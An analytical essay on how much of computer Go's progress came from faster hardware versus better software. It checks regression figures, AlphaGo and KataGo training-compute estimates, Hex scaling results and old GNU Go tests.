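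The effect on the slope can be estimated roughly, because the printed standard errors imply the average and spread of the data. The fitted line predicts a rating of 2977 for a machine of a million gigaflops, which is probably more than AlphaGo Zero used to play. If AlphaGo Zero is placed at that speed, replacing its rating of 5135 with the European 2940 changes one observation in 104 and lowers the slope from 246 to about 224, while R² stays near a half. Other AlphaGo versions with DeepMind ratings would also pull the line upwards.

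### Peak speed and useful work

Makers of GPUs and TPUs (Google's neural-network chips) publish their FLOPS. For ordinary processors, Araujo took the number of cores, the clock frequency, and the number of 32-bit operations each core can do per clock cycle from the specifications and multiplied them. A hypothetical processor with 4 cores at 3 gigahertz and 16 operations per cycle has 192 gigaflops. With 32 operations per cycle and the same cores and frequency, it has 384.

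Programs reach peak FLOPS only if they do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks do this, but a playout makes a new decision at every move and spends little of its time on such arithmetic. FLOPS therefore greatly overstate how much Monte Carlo programs gained from extra operations per cycle. The measure also doesn't account for thinking time, so a program with ten seconds a move counts the same as one with a minute.

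A steady exaggeration of speed does not affect growth accounting. If peak speed doubles twice whenever useful speed doubles once, the fitted Elo per doubling is half as large and there are twice as many doublings, so their product stays the same. Uneven exaggeration can change the result. Random errors in the speeds flatten a fitted line, which makes computing power look less important than it was, and the move from ordinary processors to GPUs around 2015 abruptly changed the relation between peak and useful speed.

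Hardware also varied from one event to the next. Wedd notes that programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, eleven months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui on its cluster. This variation helps a little in separating the effect of hardware from that of the year in a regression.

### Printed figures that disagree

Several numbers in the two documents cannot all be right.

| Quantity | Printed in the 2022 paper | Printed in the 2021 thesis | What the other figures imply |
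|---|---|---|---|
| F statistic of the Go regression | 218 | 94.6 | about 98 for the paper |
| Growth of computing power since 1990 | a hundred billion times; elsewhere 390 million times | a hundred billion times | 130 to 250 million times over 28 years |
| Share explained | 49–94% for five fields | 38–94%, 48–88% and "almost half", for chess and Go | 48% for Go and 88% for chess in the thesis |
| AlphaGo Zero's rating | 5135 | 5185 and 5135 | the thesis credits 5185 to DeepMind |

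The F statistic tests whether a line fits the data better than chance would allow. With one explanatory variable it equals R²/(1 − R²) × (n − 2), which for Go is 0.49/0.51 × 102, or 98. The printed value is 218, the same as for chess, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong column. If 218 were correct, R² would be 0.68. Either value is far higher than chance would plausibly produce. The thesis's value of 94.6 is consistent with its slope, standard error and R².

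The two growth figures, 390 million and a hundred billion, differ by a factor of more than 250. The thesis dates its Go observations from 1990 to 2018. Over those 28 years, growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year multiplies computing power by 250 million, and the unrounded 0.29 in the paper's table multiplies it by 130 million. A hundred-billion-fold increase would take about 37 years at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The 390 million is close enough to the growth implied by the fitted rate to be the right figure.

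The 38% in the thesis's abstract matches the yearly growth of computing power in chess, not any result for the strength of programs. The 94% in the same sentence comes from weather forecasting in the larger paper. The slope changed from 244 in the thesis to 246 in the paper, and R² from 0.48 to 0.49, which are harmless revisions. The regression uses 104 of the 109 programs that have data on both strength and computing power, and the omission of the other five is unexplained. Perhaps they were programs at the top of the European scale whose developers had published no rating.

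### What 49% of the variation means

Guessing the average rating for every program in the dataset would give a typical error of about 550 points, judging from the printed results. Guessing from the computer's speed, using the fitted line, would reduce that to about 400 points, or four amateur ranks. R² compares the squares of these errors, and 400² is roughly half of 550², so knowing the computer's speed removes about half of the squared error.

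The R² of 0.49 measures how closely strength followed computing power among the programs on the list, not how much of the improvement over time came from computing power, which could be a larger or smaller share. If nobody had improved a program after 1990 and all later progress had come from faster machines, hardware's share of that progress would be 100%. But if some programmers were much better than others, the differences in quality between their programs could easily hold R² down to 0.49.

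If a program's rating had instead depended only on its year, rising by the same amount annually because of better methods, computing power would still look like a good explanation, because it also rose over the years. In Thompson, Ge and Manso's data, the year accounts for 74% of the variation in computing power, so computing power would explain 74% of the variation in ratings even though faster machines had contributed nothing.

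R² also changes with the form of the equation. The researchers use the same production function as Araujo, which becomes a straight line in logarithms, so they fitted a second line to the logarithm of the ratings. R² for Go rose from 0.49 to 0.63, with the same programs and machines. Taking the logarithm compresses the highest ratings, which reduces the weight of programs like AlphaGo Zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction about games, but it would alter both the exponent on computing power (0.05 in this fit) and the R².

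Thompson, Ge and Manso stress that a linear gain in performance needs an exponential increase in computing power. In Go, this is partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Winning odds are a more natural measure of output than ratings. On a true Elo scale, ten times the computation would multiply the odds of winning by about 4, so the odds would follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6.

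### From 49% to 88%

Thompson, Ge and Manso's theory section contains the growth accounting that would show how much of the progress came from computing. Computing's contribution is the effect of a unit of computing times the yearly growth in computing, and they write that this product accounts for most of the growth. In their results, however, they report R² instead of this product. A footnote in Araujo's thesis makes the substitution explicit by defining the product as the proportion of variance explained, "in other words, the R²".

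For Go, multiplying the yearly growth in computing power, in orders of magnitude, by the Elo gained from a tenfold increase gives 0.3 × 246 = 74 Elo a year. Programs gained 84 Elo a year, so this method attributes 88% of the improvement to hardware and 12% to software, whereas R² attributes half to hardware. In chess the two methods happen to agree. Computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year and a tenfold increase was worth 242 Elo, which accounts for 34 of the 37.6 Elo that chess programs gained each year, or 90%, and R² was 88%.

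The reconstruction of Grace's estimate required a value for a stone in Elo, but this calculation needs no conversion because the 246 and the 84 are both mostly in European points. The pace of 84 points a year, or 0.84 of a rank, is also close to Grace's figure of one stone a year.

Its main weakness is that it measures the 84 Elo a year from the 1970s but the slope and the growth of computing power from 1990. The data also cover the early years less well than a 1990 start suggests. If the researchers counted years from 1970, which fits their constant, the standard errors imply that the average observation dates from about 2011, with a standard deviation of about five years. Most of the data therefore probably come from the decade after Monte Carlo tree search arrived.

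The rate of improvement since the 1990s depends heavily on how the strongest programs are rated. Ratings rose by 182 points a year from Handtalk's 1500 in 1997 to AlphaGo Zero's 5135 in 2017. If AlphaGo Zero were instead rated 2940, as a 9-dan professional on the European scale, the rate would be 72 points a year.

| What changes | Elo per tenfold increase | Orders of magnitude a year | Elo gained a year | Hardware share |
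|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 246 | 0.30 | 84 | 88% |
| Growth of computing power, unrounded | 246 | 0.29 | 84 | 85% |
| Growth of a hundred billion times in 28 years | 246 | 0.39 | 84 | 115% |
| Pace from Handtalk to AlphaGo Zero at 5135 | 246 | 0.29 | 182 | 39% |
| Pace from Handtalk to AlphaGo Zero at 2940 | 246 | 0.29 | 72 | 99% |
| Pachi on KGS, two ranks for 176 times the threads | 89 | 0.29 | 84 | 31% |

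The last row replaces the fitted slope with one program's gain from more hardware against mostly human opponents. Pachi's result against Fuego at its highest settings, 0.7 stones per doubling, equals about 230 points per tenfold increase and would leave the share at 80%. Experiments on a single program therefore support a share anywhere from a third to most of the gain.

### Leaving out the year

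The regression's only explanatory variable is computing power, so the slope also includes the effect of anything else that increased along with it and made programs stronger. The paper's figures allow a calculation of how large this omitted-variable bias could be.

The reported slope is 246 Elo for each tenfold increase in computing power. A regression of ratings on computing power would give a slope of 214 even if extra computation did nothing and better methods added a steady 84 Elo a year, because programs with more computing power tend to be newer. In a dataset where computing power grows by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year and the year accounts for 74% of the variation in computing power, a program with ten times the computing power is on average 0.74/0.29 = 2.55 years newer, and therefore 2.55 × 84 = 214 Elo stronger. Growth accounting would turn that slope into a hardware share of 74%,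 although hardware had contributed nothing.

More generally, the calculation credits hardware with its true share plus 74% of whatever software contributed. Correcting the 88% for this gives (88 − 74)/26, or 53%, and correcting the unrounded 85% gives 42%. That is again about half, but it does not confirm Grace's estimate, because the result is very sensitive to how much programs in the sample gained each year. If they gained 80 Elo a year, the corrected share is 58%. If they gained 95, it is 4%. Computing power was so closely correlated with the date that small errors in the yearly rate greatly change the split between hardware and software.

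The correction assumes that software improved at a constant rate, which it did not. Wedd writes on computer-go.info that more processor power had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Monte Carlo tree search, a software advance, then made extra computation much more useful. A single slope from 1990 to 2018 averages years when extra computation barely helped with years when it helped a great deal.

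Thompson, Ge and Manso mention tree search and its effect on strength but include no term for it in their regression. They divide the credit by the rule in Araujo's footnote. They conclude that computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)" accounts for half or more of the improvement. Tree search is such a change, so their rule assigns its gains to computing power wherever bigger machines followed. A high hardware share is therefore partly a result of this rule.

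### The defence of a causal reading

The researchers know that two rising trends can be correlated without one causing the other, and they give three arguments that computing power improved performance.

Thompson, Ge and Manso rely most on experiments by people in each field. Their example is the American weather agency, which tests whether a bigger computer would help by letting a forecast that must finish in one hour run for two. If the longer run is more accurate, the agency has evidence for a bigger computer before buying one. The playout-doubling tests in Go are a similar experiment, and they leave no doubt that more computation makes a Monte Carlo program stronger. But estimating hardware's share requires the size of the effect as well as its direction, and an experiment on one program does not confirm a slope fitted across many programs that were written by different people and also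 differed in their software.

The second argument is that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems across the five fields if they had doubted the benefit. The researchers would otherwise expect owners to buy newer machines at the same or a lower cost. In Go, they point to two peaks in spending, when MoGo used supercomputers in 2008 and when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016.

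Thompson, Ge and Manso's own rates, however, imply that the average cost of a Go system fell by about 10% a year. They report that the cost per gigaflop in Go fell by 117% a year. No price can fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the computation one dollar buys grew by 117% a year. Computing power per program grew by only 95% a year. They would expect spending to fall if owners saw no benefit from more computing power, but more likely most Go programmers had no money for bigger machines. The two peaks still show that a few teams thought extra hardware worth paying for, but those teams also had unusually good programs.

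The third argument, a statistical check in an appendix, deserves the most weight. Thompson, Ge and Manso reran the regression in first differences, comparing the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. Neighbouring programs on the list are mostly a few months apart, so a steady yearly improvement in software would add little to the difference between them. The slope for Go was 208.5 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 37. That is about one standard error below the original 246, whereas a pure time trend would have produced a slope much closer to zero. With this slope, the hardware share is 72%.

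The check controls for the passage of time but not for differences between teams. If one observation is a hobbyist's program on a laptop and the next is AlphaGo on a cluster, the difference in rating reflects both the hardware and the work of DeepMind's researchers, but the regression attributes all of it to the hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso also do not say how they ordered programs from the same year, and a different order would change the results of the differencing. The same appendix raises doubts about the chess data, because it reports 82 differences when the main regression had 31 observations. The slope for chess is 93 and is not significant at the usual levels, even though the accompanying text claims significant relationships in every area.

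R² for Go in this test is 0.24, so changes in computing power account for about a quarter of the variation in rating changes. The constant, which is the average gain when computing power does not change, is the paper's closest thing to a direct estimate of software's contribution. It is 1.45 Elo per step, with a standard error of 35. The 103 steps span 28 years, or nearly four a year, so the 95% range runs from a loss of about 250 Elo a year to a gain of about 260.

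## Estimates based on training computation, from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

Thompson, Ge and Manso counted only the computer that each program played on. This omits most of the computing used for the later versions of AlphaGo, because most of it took place during training.

### Stronger programs on fewer chips

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared four versions of AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, giving each version 5 seconds a move. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee had beaten Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. It searched with its current network at each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's preferred move and the eventual winner, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. AlphaGo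 Zero has one network instead of two and uses no playouts.

| Version | Playing hardware | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs, many machines | 3144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5185 | 327 |

The rating of 5185 is the one to use for AlphaGo Zero. The 5135 in the regression paper by Thompson, Ge and Manso is probably a copying slip, and it fits DeepMind's other results less well. AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins in 100 games against Master imply a lead of about 363 points. The lead is 327 points with a rating of 5185, and 277 with 5135. (The rating formula in DeepMind's paper also has *e* where the usual one has 10. With *e*, a gap of 200 points would mean a 62% chance of winning, but a caption in the same paper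 gives 75%, so the ratings are ordinary Elo.)

AlphaGo Lee's TPUs evaluated networks faster than AlphaGo Fan's GPUs, so the drop from 176 chips to 48 does not necessarily mean less computation. The drop from 48 TPUs to 4 almost certainly does, unless the later chips were twelve times as fast. In AlphaGo's 2016 scaling test, each doubling above 8 GPUs added an average of 54 Elo. At that rate, a twelvefold cut in chips should have lowered the rating by 194 Elo, but the rating rose by 1,446. Growth accounting on playing hardware therefore attributes −13% of the gain to hardware and 113% to software. DeepMind (2017) also charted a fall in power use from version to version, and credited it to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms.

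The 1,446-point gap is probably too large. Silver and colleagues fixed AlphaGo Fan at its 2016 rating and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, since the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But no results against humans limit the ratings above AlphaGo Lee's. In 2016, games between versions of AlphaGo overstated how much its value network added by a factor of 2.7, compared with games against other programs. If the gap here is overstated by the same factor, the real gap is about 530 points.

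Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing whichever move it rated most likely. It scored 3055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used 176 GPUs. The 2016 policy network scored 1517 when it played the same way. Most of that improvement came from training, and counting the hardware used during play doesn't measure it.

Five seconds of search added another 2,130 Elo points to the same network's rating. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, so the full-sized one, with twice as many layers, probably ran about 10,000 in 5 seconds. Going from 1 simulation to 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 160 Elo on average, three times the gain per doubling in the 2016 scaling test.

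In one experiment, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games and compared them at equal thinking time. Changing AlphaGo Lee's design to a residual one, in which shortcuts carry the results of earlier layers forward, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these changes account for about 1,200 of the 1,446 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. The gains suggest a large software share, but they also depended on a great deal of computation, because the training games came from an AlphaGo Zero that had already trained for 72 hours.

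### How much computation training took

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* measures training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. When a paper described the network and its training in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of about a third. It aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 or 3 of the true figure. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by one method and 0.0058 by the other. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1,700.

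OpenAI printed worked examples for other systems but not for AlphaGo Zero. The description by Silver and colleagues allows a rough check:

- **One evaluation.** The larger network has 79 layers in its main stack. Each needs 361 × 9 × 256 × 256, or 213 million, multiplications and as many additions. One evaluation is therefore about 34 billion operations.
- **Number of evaluations.** The 40-day run played 29 million games with 1,600 simulations a move. A blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), assumes 211 moves a game, which makes 9.8 trillion evaluations.
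- **Total.** The product is 3.3 × 10^23 operations, or 3,800 petaflop/s-days.

This estimate is a little over twice OpenAI's figure, within the margin of error OpenAI gave. It is probably too high, because the program reused its evaluation of a position when it reached that position by another route. Adjusting the network adds only about 0.2%, so nearly all the computation was self-play. An earlier 3-day run, with a network half as deep and 4.9 million games, comes to about 320 by the same count, a twelfth of the longer run.

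AlphaGo Fan's training used about 1,450 GPU-days. OpenAI rates the GPUs of that period at 5 to 10 trillion operations per second, so at one-third utilisation the total is 2.4 to 4.8 petaflop/s-days. This figure is rough and may omit the computation used to generate the 30 million self-play games for the value network.

| Version | What DeepMind published | Training computation, petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
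| AlphaGo Fan | numbers of GPUs and training times | 2 to 5, by OpenAI's method |
| AlphaGo Lee | larger networks than Fan's, trained "over several months" | too little information |
| AlphaGo Master | same method as Zero, but starting from human games | too little information |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | network, games, simulations | about 320, counted |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | network, games, simulations | about 1,700 (OpenAI); 3,800, counted |

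Estimates in dollars are even further apart. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the 3-day run used about 6,380 TPUs, based on the number of games, 0.4 seconds per move, and an assumed four TPUs in each self-play machine. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU per hour, the 3-day run would cost $3 million and the 40-day run $35 million. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. One of its two pieces of evidence is a report that DeepMind paid as much as $35 million for the hardware, which other projects also used. OpenAI thought the largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy.

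### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero at equal strength

If training counts as hardware, then better software can show itself by reaching the same strength with less training. Hernandez and Brown applied this test to Go in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They compared AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, and their calculation has two factors. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less computation. It matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so

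4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) = 7.9, or about 8 times less computation

An eightfold reduction in training computation over a year means efficiency doubled every four months. Hernandez and Brown caution that one research group achieved this over a short period, so the rate isn't comparable with the 16-month doubling they found for image recognition.

A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't specify which version of AlphaGo Zero it uses. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo Zero* reports that AlphaZero beat the 3-day version by 60 games to 40. But OpenAI's total of about 1,700 is far too large for the 3-day run and must refer to the 40-day one. If AlphaZero matched the strength of the 3-day version, the eightfold saving compares it with a run that used twelve times as much computation as the one it matched. Correcting for this turns 8 into about 0.7, which means that AlphaZero needed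 about 50% more computation than the 3-day version.

Counting chip time gives a more favorable estimate. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, of which 390,000 training steps would take 23. The 3-day run of AlphaGo Zero took about 52 TPU-years by the blog post's arithmetic, so AlphaZero reduced the computation by a factor of 2.3, if the chips were equally fast. Both estimates are well below a factor of 8. Settling the question would require DeepMind's own operation counts and the strength of each version at each stage of training.

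Hernandez and Brown also think that any comparison of this kind misses most of the software progress, because it starts only once some program has reached the target. Their example is DQN, an earlier DeepMind method that learned Atari video games. They guess that scaling it up to AlphaGo's strength could easily have taken 1,000 times more computation than AlphaGo did. Nobody would run that experiment, so measured efficiency figures don't include this gain.

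### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

Wu's own program, KataGo, allows a much better test. He compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. ELF's code, final network and training data are public. It trained on 2,000 V100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. Faster chips account for none of this 53-fold reduction, because both programs trained on the same GPU model.

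To allow for differences in engineering, Wu also compared the computation itself. He assumed that the computation for one network evaluation was proportional to *b* × *c*², where *b* is the number of blocks of layers and *c* the number of features at each point, and multiplied it by the number of evaluations in self-play. He counted KataGo's evaluations directly and estimated ELF's from its average game length and 1,600 playouts a move, minus 20% for reused positions. KataGo again used about a fiftieth as much computation as ELF. It used about a tenth as much as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained for years, though Leela Zero's total is much less certain and it had borrowed training games from ELF.

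Wu then checked the strengths in three 400-game matches against ELF. KataGo won 239 games with equal playouts, and 246 and 254 with equal time on one GPU, so it was 69 to 96 Elo stronger, with a margin of error of about 36. The two programs were about equal in strength, chips and playing time, and their final networks were the same size, so the main uncertainty is whether ELF could have stopped training sooner. For comparison, AlexNet reached almost its full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have cut Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the saving in image recognition from 44-fold to 30-fold.

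Six groups of techniques account for part of KataGo's saving in training computation. Wu retrained KataGo for about two days without each group in turn, and compared each run with the main one after the same amount of self-play. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how many Elo points a doubling of training computation added at that stage.

| Technique removed | What it does | Elo lost | Extra training needed to make up the loss | Elo per doubling of training |
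|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised playout caps | searches deeply on a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, to finish more games | 87 | 1.37 times | 190 |
| Forced playouts and pruning | makes the search try unlikely moves, then drops them from the training data if they were bad | 53 | 1.25 times | 165 |
| Global pooling | gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times | 260 |
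| Predicting the opponent's reply | adds another learning signal for each position | 74 | 1.30 times | 195 |
| Predicting ownership and score | shows the network which area of the board it misjudged | 190 | 1.65 times | 265 |
| Go-specific inputs | supplies facts such as which stones a capturing sequence threatens | 161 | 1.55 times | 255 |

The product of the six factors is 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and that some of the rest comes from infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it in steps. By Wu's formula, one evaluation by the first network took a twenty-fourth as much computation as one by the last. Every test run also enlarged its network this way, so the tests don't measure how much computation this saved. Multiplying the factors also assumes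 that the techniques work independently, and Wu did not check this by removing all six at once.

The two Go-specific groups contribute a factor of 2.6 to the 9.1, and the general ones a factor of 3.6. The balance may differ for other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) names KataGo as its closest precedent for saving computation, but warns that the best use of computation in Go, where finishing more long games helps, need not be the best in chess.

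*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study that trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, reports that KataGo's newest networks at the time had taken over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train, against 513 for Wu's 2019 run. That is at least 29 times as much, or nearly five doublings, but only about 55% of what ELF had used. The study also attributes to KataGo's changes an improvement of "several orders of magnitude" over ELF, which is more than the factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, that Wu claimed.

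### Trading training for playing computation in Hex

These comparisons leave open how to weigh training computation against playing computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can substitute for the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and can be played perfectly on small boards, so one person with rented GPUs could cover the whole range from random to perfect play.

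Jones wrote a version of AlphaZero for Hex and trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair trained on the same board size. Between random play and perfect play, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training computation rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase, or 150 per doubling. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

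Those ratings came from a fixed search of 64 positions a move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions for the 9×9 snapshots. Ten times more training computation reduced the playing computation needed for a given strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search reached its minimum of one position.

Jones was surprised that the exchange was nearly equal. He had expected playing computation to improve play much more than training computation, because a search only has to solve the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. On the other hand, a program is trained once but has to search at every move of every game. DeepMind's results for Go also suggest that training can replace some search, since AlphaGo Zero's network without search nearly equalled AlphaGo Fan. None of these studies measured the exchange rate in Go.

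### What playing hardware leaves out

Jones's result shows where growth accounting goes wrong when it counts only playing hardware. Suppose that a program's rating is

rating = S + a × log₁₀(training computation) + b × log₁₀(playing computation)

where S stands for the quality of the software, and *a* and *b* are the Elo gained from ten times more of each kind of computation. If ten times the training replaces fifteen times the playing computation, then *a* = *b* × log₁₀(15), or 1.18*b*. An author who counts only playing computation subtracts the *b* term and calls the rest software. That remainder includes the whole *a* term. A tenfold increase in training therefore appears as software progress, worth as much as a machine fifteen times faster would have added during play.

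From AlphaGo Fan to the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, training computation grew by a factor of 350 to 1,600, taking the extremes of the estimates above. At Jones's exchange rate, that equals 1,000 to 6,000 times more playing computation, or 10 to 12.5 doublings. How much of the 2,041-point gain this explains depends on how many points each doubling added.

| Elo per doubling of playing computation | Where the figure comes from | Elo due to training computation | Share of the gain |
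|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | AlphaGo in 2016, from 8 to 280 GPUs | 540 to 680 | 26 to 33% |
| 128 | Hex, from Jones's two rates | 1,270 to 1,600 | 62 to 78% |
| 160 | AlphaGo Zero with and without search | 1,590 to 2,000 | 78 to 98% |

If only playing hardware is counted, hardware's share of the same gain is zero or less, unless one of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs did the work of more than 44 of AlphaGo Fan's GPUs. Counting training computation as well raises the share to between a quarter and nearly all of the gain. The figure for Hex is rough because Jones measured the 500 Elo at a fixed number of positions, and larger networks need more computation to search each position. Applying a rate from a 9×9 board, where perfect play is within reach, to full-sized Go is even more uncertain.

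Hardware's share in this calculation also includes gains that depended on a new training method. AlphaGo Fan's policy network learned from a fixed collection of human games, and a thousand times more computation would not have added any games to it. Self-play produced new games for as long as DeepMind kept the machines running. OpenAI makes a related point about 2016 and 2017, when chips such as TPUs and training methods that could use many chips at once greatly raised the limit on useful training. The table of two programs and two machines shows the same interaction, with a faster machine in place of more training computation.

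The split is very different after 2017. KataGo in 2019 was slightly stronger than ELF with a fiftieth of the training computation, and both played on the same GPU. Hardware's share of the improvement is therefore zero if only playing hardware counts, and negative if training counts too. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings of training computation, which is worth about 850 Elo at Jones's 150 Elo per doubling, or 930 to 1,500 at the rates in Wu's tests. The estimated split thus depends on the period chosen, since progress from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero can seem to come mainly from hardware, and progress from ELF to KataGo mainly from software.

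Except for the $10 million from AI Impacts, these totals leave out the experiments that led to the final run, an omission that Hernandez and Brown list among the limits of their method. DeepMind, for instance, used the network from AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run to tune the search settings for its 40-day run. Wu's published tests of KataGo's techniques took ten training runs of about two days each, in total roughly as long as the 19-day run whose efficiency they explain.

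## Old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

Every estimate that divides a total gain between hardware and software assumes that a faster machine would have helped an old program about as much as a new one. This assumption failed for Go around 2006, when tree search let programs use extra computing power that had done little for them since about 2000. Nick Wedd notes on computer-go.info that chess programs could already use faster processors to search deeper. He gives no measurements, but users of GNU Go made some.

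### GNU Go with more time

GNU Go has a setting called the level, normally 10. At higher levels it reads further ahead in local fights and takes longer to move. Evan Daniel (2004), a developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that he thought it "fairly clear" that the program was stronger at level 12 and stronger still at level 15, but the tests on the same list are less clear.

In Yllman (2010), level 10 won 52 of 100 games against level 12, which puts level 12 somewhere between 80 Elo weaker and 55 Elo stronger. Ridgway (2004), in *statistical regression*, played level 15 against level 10 and got a 10–10 tie. He calculated that 20 games reliably reveal only a gap of about two stones, while a one-stone gap takes 67 games and a half-stone gap 264. He wasn't sure that he had set the levels correctly, and his match between level 1 and level 10, in *twogtp question*, also ended in a tie,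 15–15. Baeckeroot (2007), in *regression at level 15*, suspected that level 15 was weaker than level 10, because it had made terrible blunders at the 2006 Computer Olympiad that he didn't see at level 10, but he had tried only a few test positions.

David Doshay found the opposite. He wrote a program that ran GNU Go on a cluster to look ahead, and had ordinary GNU Go play it with a two-stone handicap. In two sets of games, which he reported in January and February 2004, ordinary GNU Go won 3 of 18 at level 10 and 7 of 18 at level 15. Level 15 took about 4.75 times as long per game, or 2.2 doublings. The scores imply a gain of about 200 Elo, or 90 per doubling, but with so few games the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 70 to a gain of 470.

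Yllman's match is the largest of these tests. He did not time it, but if the time per move grows steadily between levels 10 and 15, level 12 takes nearly twice as long as level 10. On that assumption, doubling the time per move gained GNU Go at most about 60 Elo against itself, and quite possibly nothing. By contrast, Pachi gained 380 Elo against itself from a second processor core. GNU Go also couldn't use unlimited time sensibly. When Daniel tried level 18, the program had not produced a move after eight hours.

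Doshay's cluster program is the best evidence that the older methods could benefit from more computing power. It used about 100 times as much computation as GNU Go at level 10 and won 15 of 18 games against that level while giving two stones. By the KGS formula that Ridgway used, such a score is worth two more stones, so the cluster was about four stones stronger. Doshay (2004), in *level of play*, described a separate run with heavy resources in which the program won four of eight games while giving four stones. Four stones for 6.6 doublings of computation is 0.6 stones per doubling, close to Pachi's 0.7 at its highest settings.

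But the gain required wrapping a new program around the old one, so it does not measure what hardware alone would have contributed. The opponent was also GNU Go. Daniel replied that in his own similar experiments, on the 9×9 board, the gain had been far larger against GNU Go than against other opponents.

### One rate for three decades

Grace's figure for Elo per doubling came from Monte Carlo programs, and the reconstruction of her estimate applied it to thirty years of progress, although most of those years came before Monte Carlo tree search. The table repeats the reconstruction for 1983 to 2013. It keeps the total gain at 3,000 Elo and the gain per doubling from 2006 onwards at 100 Elo, and changes only the gain per doubling before 2006. The 25 Elo in the third row is an invented middle value.

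| Value of a doubling before 2006 | Hardware share, speed doubling every 24 months | Hardware share, speed doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Elo throughout | 50% | 67% |
| Nothing from 2000 to 2006, 100 Elo before that | 40% | 53% |
| 25 Elo | 21% | 28% |
| Nothing | 12% | 16% |

Wedd's claim covers only 2000 to 2006, so by his account the second row is correct. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of faster machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but they probably helped, since programs that read out local fights could read more of them in the same time.

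The lower rows also understate hardware's contribution because they count the doublings before 2006 as wasted. A tree search running in 2007 used all of those doublings, and it would have had far fewer playouts if processors had stopped improving in 1990. How much the early doublings contributed depends on how well tree search would have played with that few playouts.

### Tree search on a machine of the 1990s

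Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) described Gobble, a program that chose moves by playing random games to the end, before this method became successful. Gobble used almost no Go knowledge beyond the rules, and Brügmann put its strength on the 9×9 board at about 25 kyu. It kept one average result for each move, regardless of when in the game the move was played. Brügmann saw that a program could also store averages for each move after particular earlier moves, and that extending this would amount to a full tree search. He postponed the idea because it would need many more random games, and his machine could play only a few hundred per move.

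According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), little happened with Monte Carlo Go for the next ten years. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried it again on 2 GHz computers in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*. Their program Oleg played 12.7 points a game better with 10,000 random games per evaluation than with 1,000, but increasing the number to 100,000 added only 3.2 points. Without a tree, extra computation soon helped much less. Looking two moves ahead made both their programs about two points worse. They suspected that taking the best of many noisy averages mostly picks out lucky ones.

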